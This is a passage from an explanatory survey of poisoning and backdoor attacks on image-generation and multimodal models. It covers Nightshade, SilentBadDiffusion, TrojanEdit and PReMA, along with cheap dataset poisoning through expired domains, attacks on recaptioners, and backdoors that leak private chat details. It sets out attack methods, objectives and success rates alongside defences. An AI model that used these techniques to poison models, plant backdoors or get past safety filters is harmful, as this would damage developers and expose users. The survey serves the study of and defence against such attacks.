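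If the 100,000 new pictures are a random sample, a word that appears with 0.04% of pictures has only about 40 clean examples among them, so 100 poisoned pictures outnumber the clean ones. The poison still has to overcome what the model learned in pre-training, but the test is very different from adding 100 poisoned pictures to a dataset of billions.

The damage also spreads to related concepts. After the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the model failed on prompts for a dragon and for a painting by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan. With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the concepts closest to the poisoned one and 5% of the time on distant ones. A developer therefore can't contain the damage by blocking a single word.

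Poisoning many concepts at once made the whole model worse. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each raised SDXL's FID from 15.0 to 39.6. But the 25,000 poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the training data, alongside 100,000 clean ones. The single-concept attack was designed to avoid needing such a large share.

### BiBadDiff and the mislabelled garbage trucks

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried a crude form of data poisoning in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. Their attack, which later work calls BiBadDiff, pastes a small pattern onto pictures that don't show garbage trucks and captions them all "A photo of a garbage truck". It leaves the developer's loss and sampler unchanged.

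They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the pictures poisoned, and then prompted it for 1,000 images of garbage trucks. In one such test, 54% of the images had the pattern but showed something other than a garbage truck, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, and 26.1% were normal. Prompts for the other classes worked as before, with an FID of about 22.9 for both the clean and poisoned models.

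Pan and colleagues call the high share of patterned outputs "trigger amplification". The pattern appeared in 73.4% of the outputs, up from about half of the training pictures captioned "garbage truck". That starting share was so high, despite a poison rate of 10%, because ImageNette's classes are about equally large and real garbage trucks also made up only roughly 10% of the data. The patterned trucks are more surprising, because no training picture showed one. The model apparently learned to associate the pattern with the caption, whatever else is in the picture.

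At a poison rate of 1%, most of the patterned outputs showed the right object, but from about 5%, most showed the wrong one. At low poison rates, Pan and colleagues defend image classifiers by training them on the diffusion model's outputs, whose labels are mostly correct, instead of on the poisoned originals. At 1%, this cut one attack's success rate from 87% to 0.65%, though in another test the rate fell only from 83% to 48%.

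### SilentBadDiffusion's scattered parts

In Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, the attacker is a copyright owner who wants to sue. The plan is to make a model reproduce a picture that it never trained on. Their method, SilentBadDiffusion, appears as SBD in Truong and colleagues' survey, and it works as follows:

1. A model that handles text and images picks out the main elements of the protected picture, about five on average, and describes each in a phrase.
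2. A segmentation model cuts each element out.
3. A language model writes new captions containing one or more of the phrases, and an inpainting model paints a new scene around the matching element.
4. A copy detector compares each new picture with the original, and the attacker regenerates any that are too similar.

After a developer trains on these pictures, the attacker enters a prompt that lists all the phrases, and the model combines the elements into a near copy. Wang and colleagues counted an output as a copy if the detector's similarity score exceeded 0.5. The closest poisoned pictures scored about 0.44 on average, so a developer who searched the training data for copies of the protected work would probably find none.

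With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced copies in 33% of attempts for Pokémon pictures and 48% for pictures made with Midjourney. For Pokémon, the rate rose from 9% in v1.1 to 33% in v1.4, then dipped to 31% in v1.5. The evidence for the paper's title is this comparison of five checkpoints of one model. Newer architectures may combine phrases better, which would help the attack, but the experiment did not test them.

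### Damaged concepts and waiting backdoors

Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion both use harmless-looking pictures with matching captions. Nightshade corrupts a concept such as "dog" for everyone who asks for it, while SilentBadDiffusion affects only prompts that contain a particular combination of phrases. SilentBadDiffusion is therefore a backdoor in the usual sense, even though its trigger contains no odd characters.

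BiBadDiff is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues call the pasted pattern a trigger because it serves as one in attacks on classifiers, where the attacker shows the pattern to the trained model. Here, the diffusion model instead generates the pattern in response to an ordinary request for a garbage truck. For a user, this is a damaged concept. *BackdoorDM* nevertheless lists BiBadDiff as a backdoor, of the type that adds a patch to the image, and includes neither Nightshade nor SilentBadDiffusion in its tables.

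*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) groups attacks by whether the captions match the images. It classes Nightshade and SilentBadDiffusion together as "clean-label" attacks, in which they do match, and puts attacks with mismatched pairs in another group. Truong and colleagues instead count SilentBadDiffusion among the backdoors, which are attacks activated by a trigger. Both choices are defensible, since sorting by captions helps a developer choose a filter, while sorting by trigger indicates whether ordinary users will notice anything. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which makes a model add a company's logo to its images without any trigger, would also be awkward to place in a scheme built around backdoors.

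### Getting into the dataset

All these attacks fail unless someone collects the poisoned pictures. LAION is a list of links, and some of the linked domains have expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that $1,000 would buy enough of these domains to replace useful pictures in LAION-400M. The researchers simulated the swap on their own copy. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, a CLIP model misclassified their chosen picture 60% of the time. CLIP doesn't generate images, so this is better evidence that attackers can get pictures into a training set than of the damage those pictures would do to an image generator.

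An attacker who buys expired domains controls the pictures but not the captions, which are already in the dataset's list. This is enough for Nightshade, because the attacker can look for links captioned "dog" and serve perturbed pictures of dogs. SilentBadDiffusion is much harder to carry out this way because it needs captions that contain specific phrases. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker buys expired addresses and changes the captions too, but with an existing list like LAION the attacker would have to find captions that already contain those phrases or wait for someone to crawl the pages again.

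### Filters and new captions

Many developers now discard the captions they find online. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) examined 13 image models in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. Three had no documentation of where their training captions came from. Of the other ten, all eight released since DALL·E 3 used a vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, to write training captions.

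Recaptioning defeats BiBadDiff's basic trick, because the captioner labels a picture of a church with a patch on it "church". It does little against Nightshade, because the captioner still labels the attack's dog pictures as dogs. Shan and colleagues found that recaptioning barely reduced the attack's success. Filters based on training loss, or on how well picture and caption match, also worked poorly. Recaptioning might partly weaken SilentBadDiffusion, whose captions are accurate, because a captioner might describe the elements in different words from the attacker's. Wang and colleagues trained only on captions written for the attack, so their results don't show whether it would.

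A filter aimed at one tool does better. LightShed, for example, catches nearly every Nightshade picture and can remove the perturbation.

Recaptioning also gives attackers something new to attack. Wu and colleagues perturb a picture of a statue so that the captioner describes a cat:

minimize D( φ(x_statue + δ), φ(x_cat) ), subject to |δ_i| < 16/255 for every i

Here φ is the captioner's image encoder. The developer's own pipeline then produces the mislabelled pair. The captioners made the intended mistake for 71% to 73% of LAION pictures and about 90% of pictures from a second collection.

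Both defences worked well until the attacker planned for them. JPEG compression before captioning reduced wrong captions to zero, and a filter that compared each picture with its caption removed every poisoned pair while discarding 5% of the clean ones. When Wu and colleagues added both defences to the attack's objective, the captioner was wrong 89% of the time despite compression, and the filter removed only 6% of the poisoned pairs. This result assumes the attacker knows the details of the developer's defences.

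DiffPure, the purification method that forgers use against Glaze, still held the rate to 1.7%. It also made clean pictures so much harder for the captioner to interpret that the usual quality threshold would discard more than a quarter of the dataset. On one graphics card, purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days, and purifying LAION-Aesthetic at that speed would take about 850 years.

The attack produced the intended wrong caption for 45% of pictures on Google's commercial captioner and 42% on Microsoft's, even though the weights of both are secret. An attacker can query these services to see which pictures work and publish only those. Microsoft told the researchers that it saw no security impact.

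### Dilution

A larger dataset contains more clean pictures of dogs, so an attacker may need more poisoned ones. For the model they trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew linearly with the amount of clean data related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of it. If that ratio holds at a scale far beyond the experiment, a concept with 240,000 clean pictures would require 4,800 poisoned ones.

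Wang and colleagues ran two separate tests on SilentBadDiffusion, one with more clean pictures and one with fewer poisoned ones. Put together and sorted by poison rate, their results look like this:

| Poisoned pictures (average) | Clean pictures | Poison rate | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
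| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Success closely tracks the share of the training set that is poisoned. The same 118 pictures gave success rates from 25% down to 1% depending on the size of the set, while 36 pictures in a small set did nearly as well as 118 in a set three times as large. One copy in about 90 attempts might still be enough for a lawsuit, but the trend suggests that the attack would work poorly against a training set of millions of pictures.

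In language models, by contrast, a backdoor's success seems to depend more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) also found that the number of poisoned samples mattered for CLIP, since at a fixed poison rate, attack success rose quickly with dataset size and then levelled off.

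The contrast with Nightshade is most likely due to competition from clean data. A rare trigger phrase occurs almost nowhere in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't counteract what the model learned about it, whereas each new clean picture of a dog counteracts Nightshade's poisoning of that concept. This doesn't fully explain SilentBadDiffusion, which also uses a trigger but builds it from ordinary phrases that may appear in clean captions. Nobody seems to have repeated the language-model experiment on an image generator, using a fixed number of poisoned pictures and pre-training sets of very different sizes.

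When the attacker controls the whole training set, clean data no longer dilutes the poison. In *Customization under Fire* (2026), the attacker trains the poisoned LoRA and then publishes it, so 15 samples were enough for nearly 100% success.

### Newer models and models in use

The best recent evidence on newer architectures comes from poisoning with wrong captions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 12,500 pictures, 3,125 of them poisoned to attack 25 concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then failed to draw the requested concept 95% of the time, SDXL 94% and FLUX 99%. These conditions favored the attack, because a quarter of the training data was poisoned and any picture that CLIP didn't recognize as the concept counted as a success. In a more demanding test, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, 2.5% of them poisoned, and it failed 97%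 of the time.

Unlike a wrong caption, which misleads any model that trains on it, Nightshade's perturbation has to fit the encoder of the model being trained, and the evidence on how well it transfers to other models is mixed. In the original tests, poisoning with 200 pictures perturbed for one of the four models still succeeded at least 72% of the time on the others. Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's creators, now write that such poison is likely to have little effect on models it wasn't computed for. There seem to be no published tests of Nightshade itself on FLUX or Qwen-Image, so it is unclear which view holds for current systems.

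There is also no public evidence that Nightshade, BiBadDiff or SilentBadDiffusion has damaged a deployed model. This lack of evidence is hard to interpret, because a developer whose new version drew dogs badly could return to an earlier checkpoint without telling anyone, and users would probably take a few odd pictures for ordinary mistakes. Shan and colleagues report that many people have downloaded Nightshade, but downloads don't show how many poisoned pictures reached a training set, or whether those pictures were designed to make the model replace dogs with the same thing.

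## Attacks that use text and images together

Poisoned training pictures, trigger words and altered noise each reach a model by a single route. Image-editing models accept two inputs at once, a picture and a written instruction. Inpainting models, which fill in part of a picture, also take a mask that marks the area to redraw. In InstructPix2Pix, an editing model built on Stable Diffusion, the denoiser's prediction becomes

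ε_θ(z_t, E(x), τ(y), t)

where E(x) is the latent of the user's picture and τ(y) is the encoding of the instruction. An attacker can alter either input or both.

The second input also makes requests harder to check. The instruction "change the total to 900" is harmless if the picture is a party budget, but it may be fraud if the picture is someone else's signed receipt. A filter that checks only the text or only the picture can miss the fraud, because neither is suspicious on its own. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniSAFE* that the same problem can arise when a model merges two harmless pictures, or when a user makes a series of edits that each look innocent. MMA-Diffusion, which surveys cite as the early example of an attack on both inputs, combined an altered prompt with an altered picture.

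A March 2026 study of backdoors found that when an attack alters both the text and the image, one of them can produce nearly all of the effect. Altering both inputs may therefore make an attack little stronger than altering one.

### Two triggers in one model

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained InstructPix2Pix with one trigger in the text and another in the image, then tested whether the model used both. They use the term "backdoor modality collapse" for cases where the model relies on the trigger in one modality (kind of input) and ignores the other trigger.

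The researchers fine-tuned the model on CelebA portraits. They trained it to reproduce the input picture when the example was an ordinary picture and caption, and to produce a fixed target picture when the example was poisoned. The three pairs of triggers were a white square with the word "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee".

They poisoned the data in two ways. In "AND" poisoning, every poisoned example contained both triggers. In "OR" poisoning, the poisoned examples were split into three equal groups, one with the text trigger, one with the image trigger and one with both. The poisoning rates were 1%, 5% and 10%. In OR poisoning, these rates applied to each group, so up to 30% of the data was poisoned.

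### How much each trigger contributes

The measurement starts with a score for the output that a set of triggers S produces:

v(S) = cos(output, target) − cos(output, clean reference)

The cosines compare CLIP encodings, so the score rises as the output moves from the normal picture towards the attacker's target. Wang and colleagues measure it with no trigger (∅), with the image trigger (I), with the text trigger (T) and with both. The image trigger's share is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the text trigger:

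φ_I = ½ [v(I) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(I, T) − v(T)]

The text trigger's share, φ_T, swaps the two roles. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit between partners. A separate measure, the interaction, shows whether the triggers achieve more together than their separate effects add up to:

interaction = v(I, T) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

Suppose the score is −0.5 with no trigger, −0.4 with only the image trigger, and 0.4 with the text trigger, with or without the image trigger. The image trigger's share is then 0.05, the text trigger's is 0.85, and the interaction is −0.1. If the backdoor instead needed both triggers, so that the score stayed at −0.5 with either one alone and rose to 0.4 with both, each share would be 0.45 and the interaction would be +0.9.

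The table gives the range over both kinds of poisoning and all three rates:

| Triggers | Image share | Text share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square and "mignneko" | 0.004 to 0.034 | 0.89 to 0.97 | −0.067 to −0.006 |
| Eyeglasses and "anonymous" | 0.093 to 0.140 | 0.74 to 0.89 | −0.219 to −0.146 |
| Stop sign and "latte coffee" | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.93 to 1.00 | −0.011 to −0.009 |

The text trigger dominated in all 18 settings, and adding the image trigger did almost no damage to the attack. The image trigger's contribution when the text trigger is already present equals the image trigger's share plus half the interaction. This contribution is between −0.003 and 0.011 in 17 settings and 0.067 in the other, with eyeglasses. The image trigger had little to add because the text trigger had already produced the target. Wang and colleagues call the combination "slightly counterproductive"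 because the interaction is always negative, but that description seems too strong given how little the image trigger changed the result.

By the same arithmetic, the eyeglasses alone raised the score by about 0.2. Some of that increase may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the model's normal task was to copy its input, and a faithful copy of a face with pasted-on glasses looks less like the clean reference.

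### Why the text trigger won

When Wang and colleagues trained models with only one kind of trigger, the image triggers succeeded 61% to 78% of the time and the text triggers 99.6%. The image triggers were weaker, but they worked on their own and failed when they had to compete with text triggers.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. The text trigger may produce stronger and more consistent gradients, so the model learns to rely on it first and then learns little from the picture. The picture also contains far more numbers than the text, so the model may discard a small patch as unimportant detail.

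The study's setup may have added to the imbalance. The model only had to copy a picture, so it didn't need the caption and could treat the text input as a trigger, but it still needed the image input to reproduce the whole face. In real editing, the model needs the instruction for every example. The study also used only one model and one image dataset.

### A backdoor that needs both triggers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanEdit*, had already seen the text trigger take over in InstructPix2Pix, using pictures from LAION, a white patch and an exclamation mark. (Their abstract says the visual trigger is often the stronger one, but their experiments show the opposite.) They then tried to balance the two triggers during training. The attack success rates were:

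| Trigger present | Ordinary training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 96.45% | 0% |
| Image only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 96.35% | 98.83% |

A test that used only the two triggers together would show almost no difference between these models, although the text trigger alone activates the backdoor in one and the other needs both triggers.

The balancing method computes a gradient for each trigger and rescales it by the ratio of their lengths, ρ = ‖G_text‖ / ‖G_image‖:

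G = (1/ρ) G_text + ρ G_image

If the text gradient has length 4 and the image gradient has length 1, ρ is 4 and the rescaled lengths are 1 and 4, so the formula swaps the two strengths instead of making them equal. More seriously, each gradient comes from training the model to produce the target in response to one trigger alone, so the printed algorithm should teach the model to react to either trigger. The algorithm doesn't explain the zeros in the table, and another group needs to confirm the result.

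If the result holds, a second trigger mainly makes the backdoor more precise. Across four editing models, Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.75%, compared with 91.75% for the best text-only attack. The share of ordinary inputs that set off the backdoor fell much further, from 11.5% to 0.25%. The drawback is that someone has to supply both triggers.

Adding a trigger to a second input doesn't by itself make a backdoor stronger. If the text trigger alone can activate the backdoor, the attacker only needs to get a word into the prompt, as with the text-encoder backdoors in "Rickrolling the Artist". Checking prompts can then help, but cleaning uploaded images won't stop the attack. A tester who tries one input at a time will miss a backdoor that needs both triggers.

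Guo and colleagues also tested TIJO, a defence that searches for triggers in text and images jointly. They count its AUCs of 0.11 to 0.41 as a failure, but scores that far below 0.5 mean that the detector often ranks clean and backdoored models in the wrong order. Reversing its rankings would turn an AUC of 0.11 into 0.89, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor is undetectable.

In some backdoor attacks, the input image can override the text prompt. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) hides the trigger in the image as an invisible watermark. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) trains an inpainting model to produce the attacker's target from any image that contains the trigger, regardless of the prompt.

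### PReMA and the fixed prompt

Some editing apps let users upload a picture but choose the instruction for them, which rules out attacks through the prompt. Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, showed that this isn't enough. Their attack, PReMA, leaves the prompt y unchanged and searches for an input picture x that makes the model produce a chosen target:

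minimize ‖ [f(x, m, y) − x_target] ⊙ m ‖²

Here f is the whole editing model and m is the mask, so only the redrawn area counts. For style transfer, the mask covers the whole picture. The attack repeats the search 300 times per picture. It needs white-box access because each repetition traces the input's effect through the model.

PReMA's objective is nearly the same as that of PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack, but its target is a picture of the attacker's choice instead of a grey one. PhotoGuard's user wants to spoil someone else's edit, while PReMA's user wants to control the result. Unlike PhotoGuard, PReMA's algorithm sets no limit on how far each colour value may change, beyond keeping it within the valid range. The researchers call PReMA the first attack to steer a model through the picture alone, although AdvI2I, which Wei and colleagues' survey covers, also works through the input image.

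Their algebraic argument for why the picture can override the text treats the denoiser as a single attention layer and solves for the input that would give the desired output. This requires inverting matrices that usually have no inverse, so their experiments are better evidence.

Wang, Ge and Wang used 50 pictures and 20 harmless prompts, with unsafe images as targets. An attempt counted as successful if a detector flagged the output, and the success rates here are averages of two detectors. On four inpainting models (two versions each of Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky), the rates ranged from 37% to 64% for sexual content and from 55% to 63% for disturbing content. For style transfer with Stable Diffusion 1.5, they were 68.5% for sexual content and 60% for disturbing content.

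An adversarial image computed for one prompt also worked with others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack's success rate for sexual content was 62% with the original prompt and 57% to 62% with four new ones. An app therefore can't rely on changing its fixed prompt to stop the attack.

Transfer between models was less reliable. Pictures computed for Kandinsky 2.2 succeeded only 11% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Pictures computed for Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded 61% of the time on Kandinsky 2.2, more than the 40% for pictures computed for Kandinsky 2.2 itself. This is strange because the attack depends on fitting the model, and the reported scores include no control with unaltered pictures that might explain it. The two detectors also disagreed widely, giving 80% and 48% in one test, and neither measures how closely the output matches the chosen target.

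PReMA is consistent with the finding that text triggers dominate in backdoor attacks. Backdoor training changes the model's weights, and the model learns whichever signal reduces the loss fastest. PReMA leaves the weights fixed and optimizes one image at a time. An image can therefore control the output of a trained model even if the model would have learned to rely on text instead during backdoor training.

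### A fourth family or a shared property

The survey by Truong and colleagues treats multimodal threats as a separate category, but also classifies them under adversarial inputs, membership inference and backdoors. The attacks described above support both choices.

"Multimodal" can be treated as a property of these attacks because they keep the aims and methods of the family they came from. PReMA is an adversarial attack, like PhotoGuard. The collapsed backdoor is a text backdoor with an unused image trigger. CLiD and SD-MIA use captions, but they are still membership tests. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) classify attacks this way in *SoK*, a survey of large multimodal models. They sort model-level attacks by whether they mislead a prediction, corrupt learning or extract information, and record the manipulated modality in a separate column.

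The reason to treat these attacks as a separate family is that some of them can't be found by examining the text and the image separately. In UniSAFE, a harmless image and a harmless instruction can together produce an unsafe image. TrojanEdit's balanced backdoor activates only when both triggers are present. Some membership tests compare an image with its text, and *FiMMIA* (2025) notes that these tests can't judge either one alone. Checking each input separately is not a suitable defence against any of these attacks.

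But a second input doesn't always help a membership test. *Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) extended text-based tests to DeepSeek-VL and InternVL, which take images as input but produce text. Including the image helped slightly when the test data resembled the training data, but masked the membership signal when it didn't.

For classification, "multimodal" works better as a property of attacks than as a fourth family, which would overlap with the other three. The label should depend on what happens when one input returns to normal, not on how many inputs the attacker altered. By that rule, the collapsed backdoor is a text attack and PReMA is an image attack. The balanced version of TrojanEdit depends on both inputs and would score clearly positive on the interaction measure.

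### Tests on editing and unified models

Unified models hold a conversation, read pictures and generate new ones in a single system. Tests of recent models mostly use ready-made requests, not computed perturbations. UniSAFE contains 6,802 of them and covers 15 models. Lee and colleagues built the requests for different tasks around the same unsafe outcomes, so that a difference in scores reflects the form of the input more than the subject. The table shows the share of requests that produced unsafe images for five of the models:

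| Model | Text to image | Editing one picture | Combining pictures | Series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not supported | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | Not supported | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

Editing was riskier than text-to-image generation for the two commercial models, but safer for every open model that supports both. The open models may be safer only because they are worse at following instructions that involve several pictures, and a failed edit is harmless. Lee and colleagues expect these risks to grow as models get better at combining inputs. Combining pictures was clearly riskier than using text alone for GPT-5, but not for Gemini 2.5. Three AI models rated the results, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with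 human ratings.

In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards designed for text missed many harmful requests made through images. They tested editing models including Nano Banana Pro, GPT Image 1.5, Seedream 4.5, Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.2 and BAGEL.

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) also planted backdoors in four open unified models. Two of these, LIQUID and Janus-Pro, generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text, rather than by diffusion. A trigger word made the model generate a picture with a chosen symbol, and that picture then made it write the attacker's message. The researchers poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning examples. In one test on Janus-Pro, picture and text both carried the attacker's content 90.3% of the time. When they linked the message directly to the trigger word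 instead, the rate was only 22.7%, because the model had to generate a whole picture between the word and the message.

Here the two modalities do strengthen each other, because the output of one step becomes the input for the next, but this chain is also a weakness. When the researchers trained LIQUID on the same pairs in both directions, from text to picture and from picture to text, the poisoned picture had to lead to two different texts, and the attack's success rate in one scenario fell from 57.2% to 2.4%. This defence works for a developer who has collected poisoned data, but not for someone who downloads a model that the attacker trained.

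The other two models, BAGEL and OmniGen2, generate pictures by diffusion. In *The Poisoned Conversation* (October 2026), Braun, Grebe and colleagues altered them so that a private fact mentioned earlier in a chat, such as a diagnosis of depression, triggers an invisible mark in a later, unrelated picture. If the user posts the picture, the attacker can read the mark. Across 13 kinds of disclosure, the attack detected an average of 70% of the affected pictures at a 1% false-positive rate. If one user in 100 had made the disclosure, about 41% of the flagged pictures would come from those users.

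This attack uses a backdoor to leak private information from the user's conversation rather than from the training data. Running the model on one's own computer doesn't prevent the leak, because the picture carries the information out. Common changes such as resizing and JPEG compression removed few of the marks. Pictures from unaltered BAGEL showed almost no trace of earlier conversation, while those from unaltered OmniGen2 showed some, especially after a user mentioned a pregnancy. The simplest protection is to start a new chat before asking for a picture, so that the private text is no longer in the model's input.
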